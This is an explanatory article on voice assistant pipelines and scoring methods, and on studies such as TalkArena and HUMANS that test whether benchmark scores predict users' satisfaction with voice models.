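# Why benchmark accuracy does not predict how people experience voice assistants

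## How does a voice assistant work, and what does a benchmark score measure?

A voice assistant, such as Siri, Alexa, Gemini or ChatGPT Voice, is software that answers spoken requests or acts on them. People use voice assistants to set timers, place calls, look things up and sometimes just talk. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), which announced a new family of voice models, reports that more than 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features. Most of these products use a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce fluent replies.

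Developers use benchmarks to compare assistants. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example, with 6,783 spoken instructions, some of them synthetic, covering eight tasks that test general knowledge, instruction-following and safety. The assistant answers every item, and its score is the average mark its answers receive under the rule.

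A benchmark tests whether an assistant gives the right answer to a prepared input. Someone using an assistant at home has no answer key and judges the whole exchange. They speak, wait, may get cut off or have to repeat a name, listen to the reply and then find out whether the phone is ringing. How well the benchmark score predicts their judgement is an empirical question, and it depends a good deal on where in the exchange things go wrong.

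### One request, step by step

Suppose someone says "call Anna at the clinic" to a phone on the kitchen table.

The phone first has to detect that the person is addressing it. Usually a small program listens constantly for a wake phrase, though a button press gives the phone an unambiguous signal. The 2026 version of Siri accepts either, as Luis A. (2026) notes in *Apple quiere dejarlo claro*. If the program misses the phrase, nothing happens. If it mistakes a voice on the television for the phrase, the assistant responds when nobody has addressed it. Question-answering benchmarks generally skip this step, because each item gives the system the request directly.

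Next, the phone must detect when the speaker has finished. The common method combines a voice activity detector, which labels each short slice of sound as speech or not speech, with a timer that ends the turn after a set length of silence. But a speaker may say "call Anna at the", then stop to remember whether Anna is at the clinic or the hospital today. A short timer would cut the request off there, while a long one makes every request feel slow. OpenAI acknowledges that its previous voice mode could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of a turn. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes developers spending years adjusting silence thresholds and padding timers to address this problem.

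Speech recognition then turns the audio into text. Names are hard to recognise because some, like "Anna" and "Hannah", differ by only one faint sound, and the rest of the sentence gives no clue which one the user said. A recogniser does better if it is given a list of likely names, for instance from the user's contacts. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists such a feature, "keyword biasing", among the tools for developers.

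Even a perfect transcript has to be interpreted. "Anna at the clinic" could mean the Anna who works there rather than the Anna from school, Anna's clinic number rather than her mobile, or the front desk of a clinic where Anna is a patient. To find out which, the assistant has to check the contact list or ask the user.

To place a phone call, a language model writes a structured instruction, such as `place_call(contact="Anna Berg", number="work")`, which other software carries out. Engineers call this a tool call or function call, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*, the specification of one of its voice models, lists it as a supported capability. In Siri, a component named the System Orchestrator chooses the resources for each request. Luis A. describes three that it can use: a set of actions inside apps, an index of the user's personal content, and whatever is on the screen. The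 phone call can still fail at this point if, for example, a permission is missing or the number is out of date.

Finally, speech synthesis turns a reply such as "Calling Anna at the clinic" into sound. The reply and the action are separate outputs, so the assistant can announce a call that it never placed, or place the right call after a long, unwanted reply.

### Cascaded, audio-native and full-duplex designs

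A cascaded voice assistant runs speech recognition, a text language model and speech synthesis as separate programs, each passing its output to the next. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models this way. Most deployed systems still use this design, according to *DuplexCascade* (2026), which proposes a new variant of it. *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs* (2026) lists customer-service calls at DoorDash and GE Appliances and voice commands at Comcast as examples.

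A cascade can use the best text model on the market as its middle stage, and a developer can read the transcript to see which stage failed. But the language model receives only the words. *C3* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, notes that speech recognition discards intonation. "You called Anna" and "You called Anna?" can reach the model as the same three words. Each handoff between stages also takes time.

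An audio-native model takes sound directly as input, without a separate transcript. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode was one. Google used the term in the name of Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, which Xu and Sainath presented as a model for live voice agents in *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*. Wu and Ding (2026) announced Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, and the model took over running Google's Gemini Live feature in March 2026. Li and Crew (2026) introduced its latest successor, Gemini 4 Live, on 2 December in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*.

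A voice assistant that takes in sound directly may still wait for silence before it answers, as Advanced Voice Mode did. A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) includes in its definition overlapping speech, "backchannels" (such as a listener's "mhm") and "barge-ins" (interruptions). The research lab Kyutai released Moshi, an early full-duplex language model, in 2024. Moshi processes the user's audio, its own text and its own audio as three synchronized streams. ChatGPT Voice has been full-duplex since July 2026, when it moved to GPT-Live, which hands harder work to a text model in the background. OpenAI opened a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, to outside developers on 19 November, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026).

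The labels can be confusing because they overlap. "Cascaded" and "audio-native" describe what passes between the parts of a system, while "full-duplex" describes when the system can listen, so a cascade can also be full-duplex. *DuplexCascade* does this by splitting the conversation into very short "micro-turns", so that the language model doesn't have to wait for a complete utterance.

Some major products are hard to classify. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026) covers the new model's speed and voices but not whether it listens while it talks. Apple writes that it added audio capabilities when training its third generation of foundation models, the family behind the new Siri. One of these models, AFM 3 Core Advanced, generates both text and speech on some Apple devices, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. Neither fact establishes whether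 Siri receives a request as audio or as a transcript.

### How small errors add up

Whatever the design, several things have to go right before Anna's phone rings. Say that hearing, interpreting and acting each succeed 97% of the time, and that they fail independently, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely. Then the whole request succeeds with probability

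0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.913

or about 91%. Three parts that each look nearly perfect make an assistant that fails almost nine requests in a hundred. Someone who makes ten requests a day would get through a whole day without a failure only about 40% of the time.

Treating the stages' failures as independent is a simplification. In real kitchens failures cluster, because a running dishwasher or a rambling request can trip up more than one stage at once. If all the failures fell on the same 3% of requests, the assistant would succeed 97% of the time. If no two failures ever fell on the same request, it would succeed 91% of the time (100 minus three times 3). The independent estimate is very close to the bottom of this range, so clustering makes the average success rate higher than the multiplication suggests. However, clustering also concentrates the failures on particular places and people,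 such as users whose accents the recogniser handles badly.

Later stages can also repair earlier mistakes. If the recogniser writes "Hannah" and the contact list has an Anna but no Hannah, a well-designed assistant calls Anna. But the 97% figures depend on where they were measured, and a rate from clean recordings may not hold next to a running dishwasher. An audio-native model combines speech recognition and interpretation, so developers can no longer measure those two rates separately, but if the model gets the name wrong, the assistant still calls the wrong person.

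### Four ways to mark an answer

Exact match is the strictest common rule for question answering:

exact match = answers identical to a reference answer ÷ number of questions

Scorers usually ignore capitals, punctuation and words like "the" before comparing an assistant's answer with the reference answer. Suppose the question is where Anna works and the reference answer is "the clinic on Mill Road". An assistant that answers "Mill Road clinic" still gets zero, though a listener would accept it.

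Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision (P) is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

"Mill Road clinic" has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/4, so it scores 0.86, which seems fair. But "the clinic on Hill Road", which would send a visitor to the wrong street, shares three of its four counted words with the reference and scores 0.75. "Anna is at the clinic on Mill Road today" is correct and natural but scores only 0.67, because its extra words lower the precision. The measure works adequately for short written answers, but for spoken replies it can rank a wrong answer above a right one.

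Word error rate is the standard measure for speech recognition. It counts substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I) words against the number of words actually spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

If a voice assistant transcribes "call Anna at the clinic" as "call Hannah at the clinic", one of the five words is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%. Transcribing it as "call Anna at clinic" also gives a rate of 20%, but the call still goes through. The formula weights every word equally, although the caller cares mostly about the name.

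Task success ignores the wording and checks the result:

task success = requests carried out correctly ÷ requests attempted

If the phone dials Anna's clinic number, the request scores 1. If it dials her mobile, the request scores 0, no matter how well the assistant words its spoken confirmation. Benchmark tables often label this score "Pass@1", meaning success on a single attempt. In one announcement, for example, OpenAI reports the fraction of 97 spoken banking-support tasks that a voice agent completes. The announcement also includes one test that scores the sequence of tool calls and another that scores the spoken answer. Separate tests are reasonable, since an assistant can get one right and the other wrong.

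Of the four, task success comes closest to what the caller wanted. It still leaves out the waiting, the interruptions and the number of times the caller had to repeat the name. Like every score, it also depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose. Wu and Ding report that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 90.8% on a test of multi-step function calling from audio, and 36.1% on a test of following complex instructions amid interruptions and hesitations. Neither score measures the model's accuracy across all tasks.

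### From choices to a preference score

Another approach drops the answer key and has people choose. A rater tries two assistants, or hears two replies, and picks the better one. With many assistants and thousands of choices, raw win rates mislead, because some systems faced weaker opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each system a strength s and assuming that

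probability that A beats B = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

Evaluators then look for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Most leaderboards convert these strengths to the scale of Elo ratings, which come from chess. With R for the rating, the same formula becomes

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

An assistant rated 1100 should beat one rated 1000 with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. The Elo method itself uses the same formula but adjusts the ratings after each comparison, while a Bradley-Terry fit estimates them from all the choices at once.

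The Elo formula also works in reverse, converting a preference rate into a rating gap. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time after matched conversations of five to ten minutes. That rate corresponds to a gap of about 197 Elo points.

Only the differences between ratings affect the model's predictions, so adding 500 points to every system's rating changes no prediction. A higher rating does not show that an assistant is good, since two very bad assistants can be 197 points apart. The model also assumes that all systems can be ranked on a single scale from worse to better. If users prefer A to B for its speed, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its voice, no set of ratings can represent those preferences.

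### What a correlation does and does not show

To find out whether benchmark scores predict what users think, researchers usually compute a correlation. Take several assistants, and let x be each one's benchmark score and y its average user rating, with x̄ and ȳ for the means. Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Pearson's correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they lie on a falling straight line. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only how closely the two orderings agree.

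Benchmark results and user ratings can be highly correlated and still disagree in ways that matter. Suppose a benchmark ranks five assistants 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and users rank the same five 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's correlation is 0.8, which most researchers would call strong, yet a buyer who chose the benchmark's top assistant would get the one users ranked second. Correlation also doesn't show whether the ratings are high or low. If three assistants have benchmark scores of 80, 85 and 90 and user ratings of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 out of 5, Pearson's correlation is 1, even though users rate all three poorly.

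The correlation between benchmark scores and user ratings, r, also depends on which systems researchers include and whether they compare whole assistants or single conversations. Adding one old and very bad assistant to a group of similar good ones usually raises r sharply, because the bad one gets both low scores and low ratings. Averaging over thousands of conversations evens out the effects of a noisy dishwasher, a mumbled name or the user's mood, but these effects remain when researchers compare single conversations. A correlation of 0.9 across ten assistants is therefore compatible with one of 0.2 across single conversations.

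## How well have benchmark scores predicted users' ratings?

Two studies have tested this directly. In each, researchers ran several voice systems through a set of benchmarks and also paid people to talk to them. Li, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found no benchmark that tracked users' preferences closely. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, found a correlation of 0.85 between scores on a large set of benchmarks and users' satisfaction. William Held and Diyi Yang worked on both studies, but the studies measured different things, and neither tested more than seven systems on people.

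### TalkArena: one spoken request, two written answers

Li and colleagues built a website, TalkArena, where participants spoke a request and then read answers from two anonymous systems. Participants picked the better answer or called a tie, and could add a reason. The site gave no example tasks and asked people to try whatever they would expect a voice assistant to do. The 484 participants lived in the United States, had used chatbots before and earned $2.50 for ten votes. Li and colleagues collected 500 votes on each of the 15 possible pairs of six systems, 7,500 in all, and used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into preference scores.

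Five of the systems were audio-native: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, Typhoon (a Thai-English model) and DiVA, an academic model trained to imitate a text model. The sixth was a cascade of Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, and Llama 3 8B, a small text model from Meta. The participants liked the cascade best, followed by DiVA, GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen2-Audio and Typhoon.

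The benchmarks ranked the models very differently from users. Li and colleagues used 20 existing datasets covering 14 kinds of task, from transcription to detecting sarcasm. GPT-4o came first on six of the 14 tasks and in the top three on 11. The cascade reached the top three only on classifying accents, and at least one audio-native model beat it on every task. Typhoon was the best at following spoken instructions, but users ranked it last. Users ranked DiVA second, even though it had a word error rate of 83% when asked to transcribe.

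People preferred the cascade mostly because they asked questions that a transcript captures well. Li and colleagues listened to 100 of the recordings and classed half as requests for knowledge, such as "What is galaxy?", 17% as requests for advice, 16% as chat and 10% as tasks like summarising a book. Few of these depend on tone of voice, so the answers differed in their writing, which text models do well. In a sample of 100 explanations for votes, 31% mentioned the level of detail, 24% helpfulness, 12% whether the answer came in the right language, 11% accuracy and 11% how human the model seemed. People disagreed about how human a model should seem, since some liked a friendly, inquisitive tone and others liked answers acknowledging that the model could not have opinions.

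The format also put some of the losing systems at a disadvantage. Typhoon and Qwen2-Audio occasionally replied in Thai or Chinese to people who had spoken English. GPT-4o was the only one of the six systems tuned for speaking aloud, and Li and colleagues think this style probably lost it votes because people read the answers instead of hearing them. The cascade's win is real, but it shows only that people preferred its written answers to plain questions.

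To compare the users' ranking with each benchmark's, Li and colleagues used Spearman's correlation and also Kendall's tau, which counts pairs:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The highest tau for any dataset was 0.33. With 15 pairs, that means the best benchmark put about ten pairs in the same order as users' ratings and about five in the opposite order. The highest Spearman correlation was 0.49.

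Li and colleagues then tested whether several benchmarks together would predict preferences better. They used a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict each vote from the differences between the two systems' benchmark scores. Those differences explained about 30% of the variance in preferences, but this is a rough figure. It does not cover all 20 datasets, because the researchers first removed 15 features that overlapped too heavily with the others. Adding each system's identity to the model raised the share to 99%. But a benchmark score is fixed for each system, so six systems provide little data for separating the effect of scores from that of identity. In an appendix to the preprint, *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025), a simpler regression gave similar results overall, except that the estimated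 effect of the speech recognition tests became positive.

Only two datasets had a significant positive link with preference in the regression. The stronger link is strange because it was with a test of guessing the speaker's age from a recording, on which every system did worse than random guessing would. The scoring rule, a version of F1 averaged over the possible answers, partly explains this. With seven equally common age bands, random guesses score about 14 out of 100, while a system that gives the same band every time scores about 4, because it gets zero for the other six. Differences between scores this low reflect how a system spreads its wrong answers. The users' favourite was also a cascade whose language model receives only words, so it cannot judge age from a voice. Li and colleagues suspect that the test measured systematic biases in the models rather than a real ability. The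 other link, with a spoken question-answering test, is easier to believe. The test's makers wrote its questions from transcripts, so it measures roughly what most participants were asking for.

### HUMANS: ten minutes of conversation

Gan and colleagues studied conditions much closer to ordinary use. In their study, 776 native English speakers in the United States each had one spoken conversation of up to ten minutes with a randomly chosen system. A fifth of the conversations were free chat, two fifths had a goal, such as planning a week of meals, and two fifths required the assistant to operate simulated software for shopping, messaging, calendars or flights. Afterwards, participants rated the system from 1 to 6 on overall satisfaction, understanding, naturalness, response quality and task effectiveness.

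The benchmark was also broader, combining 40 tasks and 15,964 test items from five existing collections. It covered areas including speech recognition, question answering, function calling, emotion recognition, response time and the sound quality of the reply. Gan and colleagues put every task on a scale from 0 to 1 and weighted them equally in the average. They tested 18 models on the tasks and chose seven for the conversations.

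| System | Overall satisfaction | Understanding | Naturalness | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 4.98 | 5.37 | 4.37 | 0.575 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 5.19 | 4.22 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4o-mini in a cascade | 4.51 | 5.16 | 4.13 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.21 | 4.87 | 4.00 | 0.575 |
| Voxtral Small | 3.98 | 4.62 | 3.85 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 3.69 | 4.74 | 3.55 | 0.466 |
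| Ultravox 8B | 3.34 | 4.04 | 3.06 | 0.384 |

The Pearson correlation between satisfaction and benchmark scores is 0.85. For 17 of the 21 pairs of systems, the order by benchmark score matches the order by user satisfaction, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.62.

The benchmark failed to predict users' preferences in four pairs of systems. In three, users preferred the system with the lower score: GPT-4o-audio over Gemini, and the cascade over both Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral. In the fourth, GPT-4o-audio and Qwen3-Omni tied at 0.575 after rounding, but their user ratings differed by 0.77 points on a six-point scale, almost half the gap between the best and worst systems.

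Even a direct measure of success did not predict satisfaction much better. In the conversations that involved software, Gan and colleagues measured the share of required steps that each system completed. Across the seven systems, that share had a correlation of 0.87 with satisfaction in the same conversations. GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 55.7% of the steps and Qwen3-Omni only 36.6%, yet users rated Qwen3-Omni higher, at 3.73 against 3.52. The likely reason is GPT-4o-mini-audio's voice. Among the people who complained about that system, 30.9% mentioned that its voice or language kept changing, more than four times the average rate.

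### Complaints and ratings point in different directions

Of the 741 people who left written or spoken feedback, 621 expressed some dissatisfaction or suggested an improvement. Gan and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to sort these comments into 25 categories, and a comment could belong to more than one.

| Complaint | Share of the 621 |
|---|---|
| Robotic or unnatural speech | 42.8% |
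| Failure to carry out the task | 23.7% |
| Slow responses | 23.0% |
| Stilted conversation | 18.8% |
| Overly long replies | 17.2% |
| Misunderstood intent | 13.2% |
| Poor speech recognition | 8.7% |
| Incorrect or unreliable information | 4.7% |

Wrong information, which question-answering benchmarks are designed to detect, ranks near the bottom of the complaints. A sample of native speakers from one country is too narrow to support Gan and colleagues' conclusion, based on the 8.7% figure, that speech recognition is largely solved. The figure for robotic speech may partly reflect a single synthetic voice from OpenAI, which five of the seven systems used. However, the two systems that generated their own speech drew the complaint nearly as often, at about 40%.

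Across the 776 conversations, overall satisfaction correlated most strongly with task effectiveness (0.78) and response quality (0.77), followed by understanding (0.67) and naturalness (0.63). This suggests that improving the voice is not the quickest way to make users happier. GPT-4o-audio had the highest satisfaction even though it drew the most complaints about slowness, from 38.6% of its dissatisfied users.

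A common complaint can have little effect on satisfaction. If nearly every system sounds a bit robotic, people will mention it after both good and bad conversations, so it will explain little of the difference between a 5 and a 2. A failed flight booking is rarer but ruins the conversation. Still, these correlations do not establish what causes satisfaction. The same person gave all five ratings at once, so a general good or bad mood pushes them in the same direction. Participants also earned an extra dollar for completing a set task, on top of about $2.75, which may have made task completion matter more to them than it would at home. When Gan and colleagues averaged the ratings by system, the difference disappeared, with naturalness correlating with satisfaction at 0.97 and task effectiveness at 0.96.

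### The regression that reached 0.98

The plain benchmark average gives a test of emotion recognition the same weight as a test of function calling. Gan and colleagues therefore tried to learn better weights with ridge regression, which finds a weight for each test item so that the weighted sum comes close to the users' ratings, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is essential because, with 100 items and six or seven systems, countless sets of weights would fit the ratings perfectly, and most of them would be useless for predicting a new system's ratings.

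Using 100 carefully selected items, the regression's predictions reached a correlation of 0.978 with satisfaction. All 15,964 items gave 0.949.

Those numbers are inflated, as Gan and colleagues acknowledge, because of how they did the leave-one-out test. They left out one system, fitted the regression weights to the other six, and then computed the correlation between predicted and actual ratings for all seven. They repeated this for each system and averaged the correlations. In every round, six of the seven predictions were for systems used to fit the weights, so the correlation could be high even if the prediction for the left-out system was poor.

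In a fairer test, reported in an appendix, Gan and colleagues fitted the weights to five of the seven systems and checked whether the regression ranked the other two correctly. They did this for all 21 pairs. With the full benchmark, the regression ranked 18 pairs correctly, against 17 for the plain average. Learning weights raised the proportion from 83% to 88% with the 100 selected items, or about one more pair in 21, but lowered it from 83% to 76% with 100 items chosen at random. The regression may well help, but by far less than the rise from 0.85 to 0.98 suggests.

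### What six or seven systems can establish

A correlation from seven systems is very uncertain, and Fisher's transformation gives a way to calculate how uncertain. It converts r to a quantity z whose error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) = ½ × ln(1.851 ÷ 0.149) ≈ 1.26

The standard error of z depends only on the number of systems, n:

standard error = 1 ÷ √(n − 3) = 1 ÷ √4 = 0.5

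A 95% interval for z is then 1.26 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or 0.28 to 2.24. Converting both ends back to correlations gives 0.27 to 0.98. The HUMANS result is therefore compatible with anything from a weak link between benchmarks and satisfaction to a nearly perfect one. More conversations would barely narrow the interval, because n is the number of systems rather than people.

The same calculation for the best Spearman correlation in TalkArena, 0.49 with six systems, gives an interval from about −0.53 to 0.93, though the method is only approximate for ranks. With six systems, Spearman's correlation has to reach 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a fairly strong link could easily have gone undetected. Li and colleagues also compared all 20 datasets with a single ranking of the same six systems, so an unusual selection of systems would distort all 20 comparisons. The 20 weak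 results may therefore not be much better evidence than one.

The two results are thus statistically compatible. A true correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 could have produced either.

### Why the two studies could both be right

There are also good reasons to expect a real difference between the two settings.

One difference between the studies is how much the systems varied in quality. Li and colleagues tested only the six best of their nine candidates with users. Gan and colleagues deliberately chose a varied group, including Ultravox, which was far behind on both measures. Without Ultravox, the HUMANS correlation falls from 0.85 to 0.72. Among the five systems that users liked best, it is 0.49. These figures are even less certain because they come from fewer systems, but the pattern is what one would expect if benchmarks are good at identifying a poor system and much less good at ranking decent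 ones.

The benchmarks also measured different things. Nine of TalkArena's 14 kinds of task concern the speaker's state or identity, such as emotion, humour, gender or accent, and participants rarely asked for these. The HUMANS collection includes some of these too, but adds function calling, open-ended dialogue, speed and sound quality, all of which its participants experienced directly.

Averaging many tasks does not by itself explain the difference. A plain average of the published TalkArena scores, leaving out speech recognition because it is an error rate, puts GPT-4o first, followed by Gemini, Qwen2-Audio, Typhoon, DiVA and the cascade. Spearman's correlation between that order and the users' order is −0.43. The first four systems come in the same order in both lists, so the disagreement comes entirely from DiVA and the cascade, which are the bottom two on the benchmarks and the top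 two with users. Both get their way of answering from a text model. In HUMANS, too, the cascade ranked lower on the benchmark (fifth) than with users (third). A system that receives only the words will score lower on a benchmark with many tests of hearing other things, whether or not users need it to hear them.

Whether people read or hear the answers may also affect their ratings. TalkArena's participants read the replies and mentioned detail most often, generally wanting more of it. HUMANS's participants listened, and one in six of those with a complaint said the replies were too long. Listeners can't skip a paragraph as readers can, so the same reply could easily win in one study and irritate people in the other.

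Finally, TalkArena collected a vote after a single exchange, whereas a typical HUMANS conversation had 15 to 25 turns. Almost any modern model can look good when answering a single question such as "What is galaxy?" Over ten minutes, a less capable system has many more chances to lose track of the conversation or fail at the task, so differences in ability should show up more clearly in the ratings.

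### The comparison with text chatbots

Li and colleagues contrast their result with text chatbots, where they report that popular benchmarks correlate above 0.8 with users' preferences. Researchers usually measure these preferences with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a request, compare two anonymous replies and vote for the one they prefer.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 chatbots with Chatbot Arena's and found a Spearman correlation of 0.94. AlpacaEval has 805 written requests, and for each one a language model chooses between the tested chatbot's reply and a reference chatbot's. This judge favored long replies. One model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Dubois and colleagues estimated what the judge would have chosen had both replies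 been equally long, and the correlation rose to 0.98.

In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) compared several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena for 23 chatbots. The correlation for length-controlled AlpacaEval was only 0.75, lower than previously reported. They suggest this is because stronger models are harder to tell apart. IFEval, which uses simple programs to check whether a reply obeys instructions such as those about format, had the highest correlation of the established benchmarks, at 0.92. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.97, so the close match for text is much better established than any result for voice.

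A benchmark's correlation with users' ratings also depends on how much the systems differ. Recalculated from the scores that Liu and colleagues publish, IFEval's correlation with the Arena ranking is 0.90 for all 23 chatbots but only about 0.4 for the top ten. A text benchmark that correlates strongly with the ranking across all chatbots may therefore be a poor guide for choosing between two leading products, which is the choice most people face.

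*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on 160 benchmarks with the judgements of 2,104 paid annotators and found that most benchmarks correlated strongly with those judgements. Judgements on safety and adversarial prompts correlated negatively with most benchmarks, and those on open question answering had almost no relation to most of them, even though several benchmarks test question answering. But the study covers only four models, all from Meta's Llama 2 family and differing mainly in size, so almost any two measures that improve with size will correlate. With four models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.9 runs from −0.45 to nearly 1.

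Some text products also lack a close match between benchmark scores and users' ratings. For chatbots that search the web and write up what they find, *DR-Arena* (2026) reports that two fixed benchmarks correlated negatively with users' votes. Its own automated test had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with those votes, based on six models.

Text benchmarks that predict users' votes well probably do so because they resemble those votes. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena both compare two written replies to one written request, and neither involves speech or pauses. A voice benchmark that scores a transcript of the answer leaves out much more of what its users will judge.

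### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have directly repeated either voice study, TalkArena or HUMANS. Public rankings such as Voice Showdown and those of the testing firm Artificial Analysis cover newer models but are designed differently. Participants in the two studies rated models from 2025 or earlier, and none of the conversations used a full-duplex product like the current ChatGPT Voice.

The closest later result is less encouraging than either. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between how often people mistook speech-to-speech systems for humans and the systems' reasoning accuracy on MMAU-Pro, a benchmark of audio understanding. But sounding human is not the same as satisfying users, and some TalkArena participants disliked it when systems sounded human.

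*VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 between its automatic scores and human ratings of 1,050 sampled responses. This is good evidence that the automatic grader marks answers much as a person would. It is weaker evidence about users' ratings, because the judges graded finished responses to someone else's requests and never had to wait for an answer or repeat a question.

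## Do current voice models rank the same on accuracy and on preference?

They do not, at least when accuracy means solving logic puzzles. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* had a reasoning score, a preference score and a task success rate for 25 configurations. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as how much it may reason before it speaks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its minimal setting ranked first in preference and got 71.3% of the reasoning questions right. Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus got 99.2% right but ranked second to last in preference.

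### Logic puzzles and phone calls

The reasoning score comes from Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken questions adapted from a difficult text benchmark. The questions are split evenly among four tasks: judging whether an argument is valid, working out whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start, counting the fruit or other items in a list, and deciding who is lying in a chain of accusations. Synthetic voices read the questions, the model answers aloud, and a separate language model marks the answer right or wrong.

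Big Bench Audio was hard for voice models when it was new. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) reported 92% for GPT-4o in text and 66% for its speech version. Now 12 of the 25 configurations score above 95%, so the test no longer separates them by much.

The scoring ignores how an answer sounds. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its judge to recognise correct answers more reliably in long replies, including those that discuss wrong alternatives first (*Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*). This is a sensible way to measure reasoning, but few callers want to listen to such replies.

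The preference score comes from the Speech Agent Arena, which opened in August 2026. Paid participants receive a scenario, carry it out in separate live calls with two models whose names are hidden, and then have to choose one. In the example in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, the participant is a new dental patient who wants Tuesday at 9:30, or the earliest free morning if that slot is taken. The model plays the receptionist and can use software to look up the patient and book a slot. Fifteen of the 35 scenarios require actions like these. The other 20 only require information, such as a swimming pool's Sunday hours. Artificial Analysis calculates the scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with the score of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 fixed at 1000.

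For the 15 scenarios with actions, the firm also calculates task success. A language model first discards calls in which the participant abandoned the scenario or the record is unclear. It then checks whether the assistant made the right final tool calls, with the right details and nothing extra, so a pleasant assistant that books the wrong day still fails.

### A weak correlation across 25 configurations

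Here are nine of the 25, in order of preference. The delay is the average wait for the first sound of an answer.

| Configuration | Reasoning | Preference | Task success | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 71.3% | 1078 | 74.1% | 0.96 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7% | 1063 | 94.6% | 1.18 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 1062 | 94.8% | 0.81 s |
| Phonic 1.1, high | 99.5% | 1051 | 93.0% | 0.80 s |
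| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 89.0% | 1001 | 90.2% | 1.24 s |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 81.4% | 1000 | 87.9% | 0.81 s |
| Gemini 4 Live, high | 98.3% | 949 | 90.8% | 0.39 s |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 99.2% | 844 | 87.4% | 1.54 s |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime | 59.0% | 816 | 29.5% | 0.79 s |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its minimal setting scores 234 Elo points higher than Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus. By the Elo formula, people would choose Gemini in about 79% of direct comparisons.

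Across all 25 configurations, preference has a Pearson correlation of 0.24 with reasoning and 0.47 with task success. The rank correlations are lower, at 0.13 and 0.42.

These figures depend heavily on a few models. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime is last in reasoning, preference and task success. Without it, the correlations drop to 0.07 and 0.27. But leaving out all four Alibaba models, three of which score well on reasoning but are unpopular, raises the correlation between reasoning and preference to 0.37.

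The configurations are not independent either. Ten are OpenAI's and five are Google's, and two settings of the same model have much in common. Treating all 25 as independent gives 95% intervals of −0.17 to 0.58 for reasoning and 0.09 to 0.73 for task success, but the real uncertainty is larger. Still, only a very unusual selection of models would hide a correlation as strong as the 0.85 in HUMANS. HUMANS averaged 40 varied tasks, though, so a single set of logic puzzles was much less likely to produce such a strong correlation.

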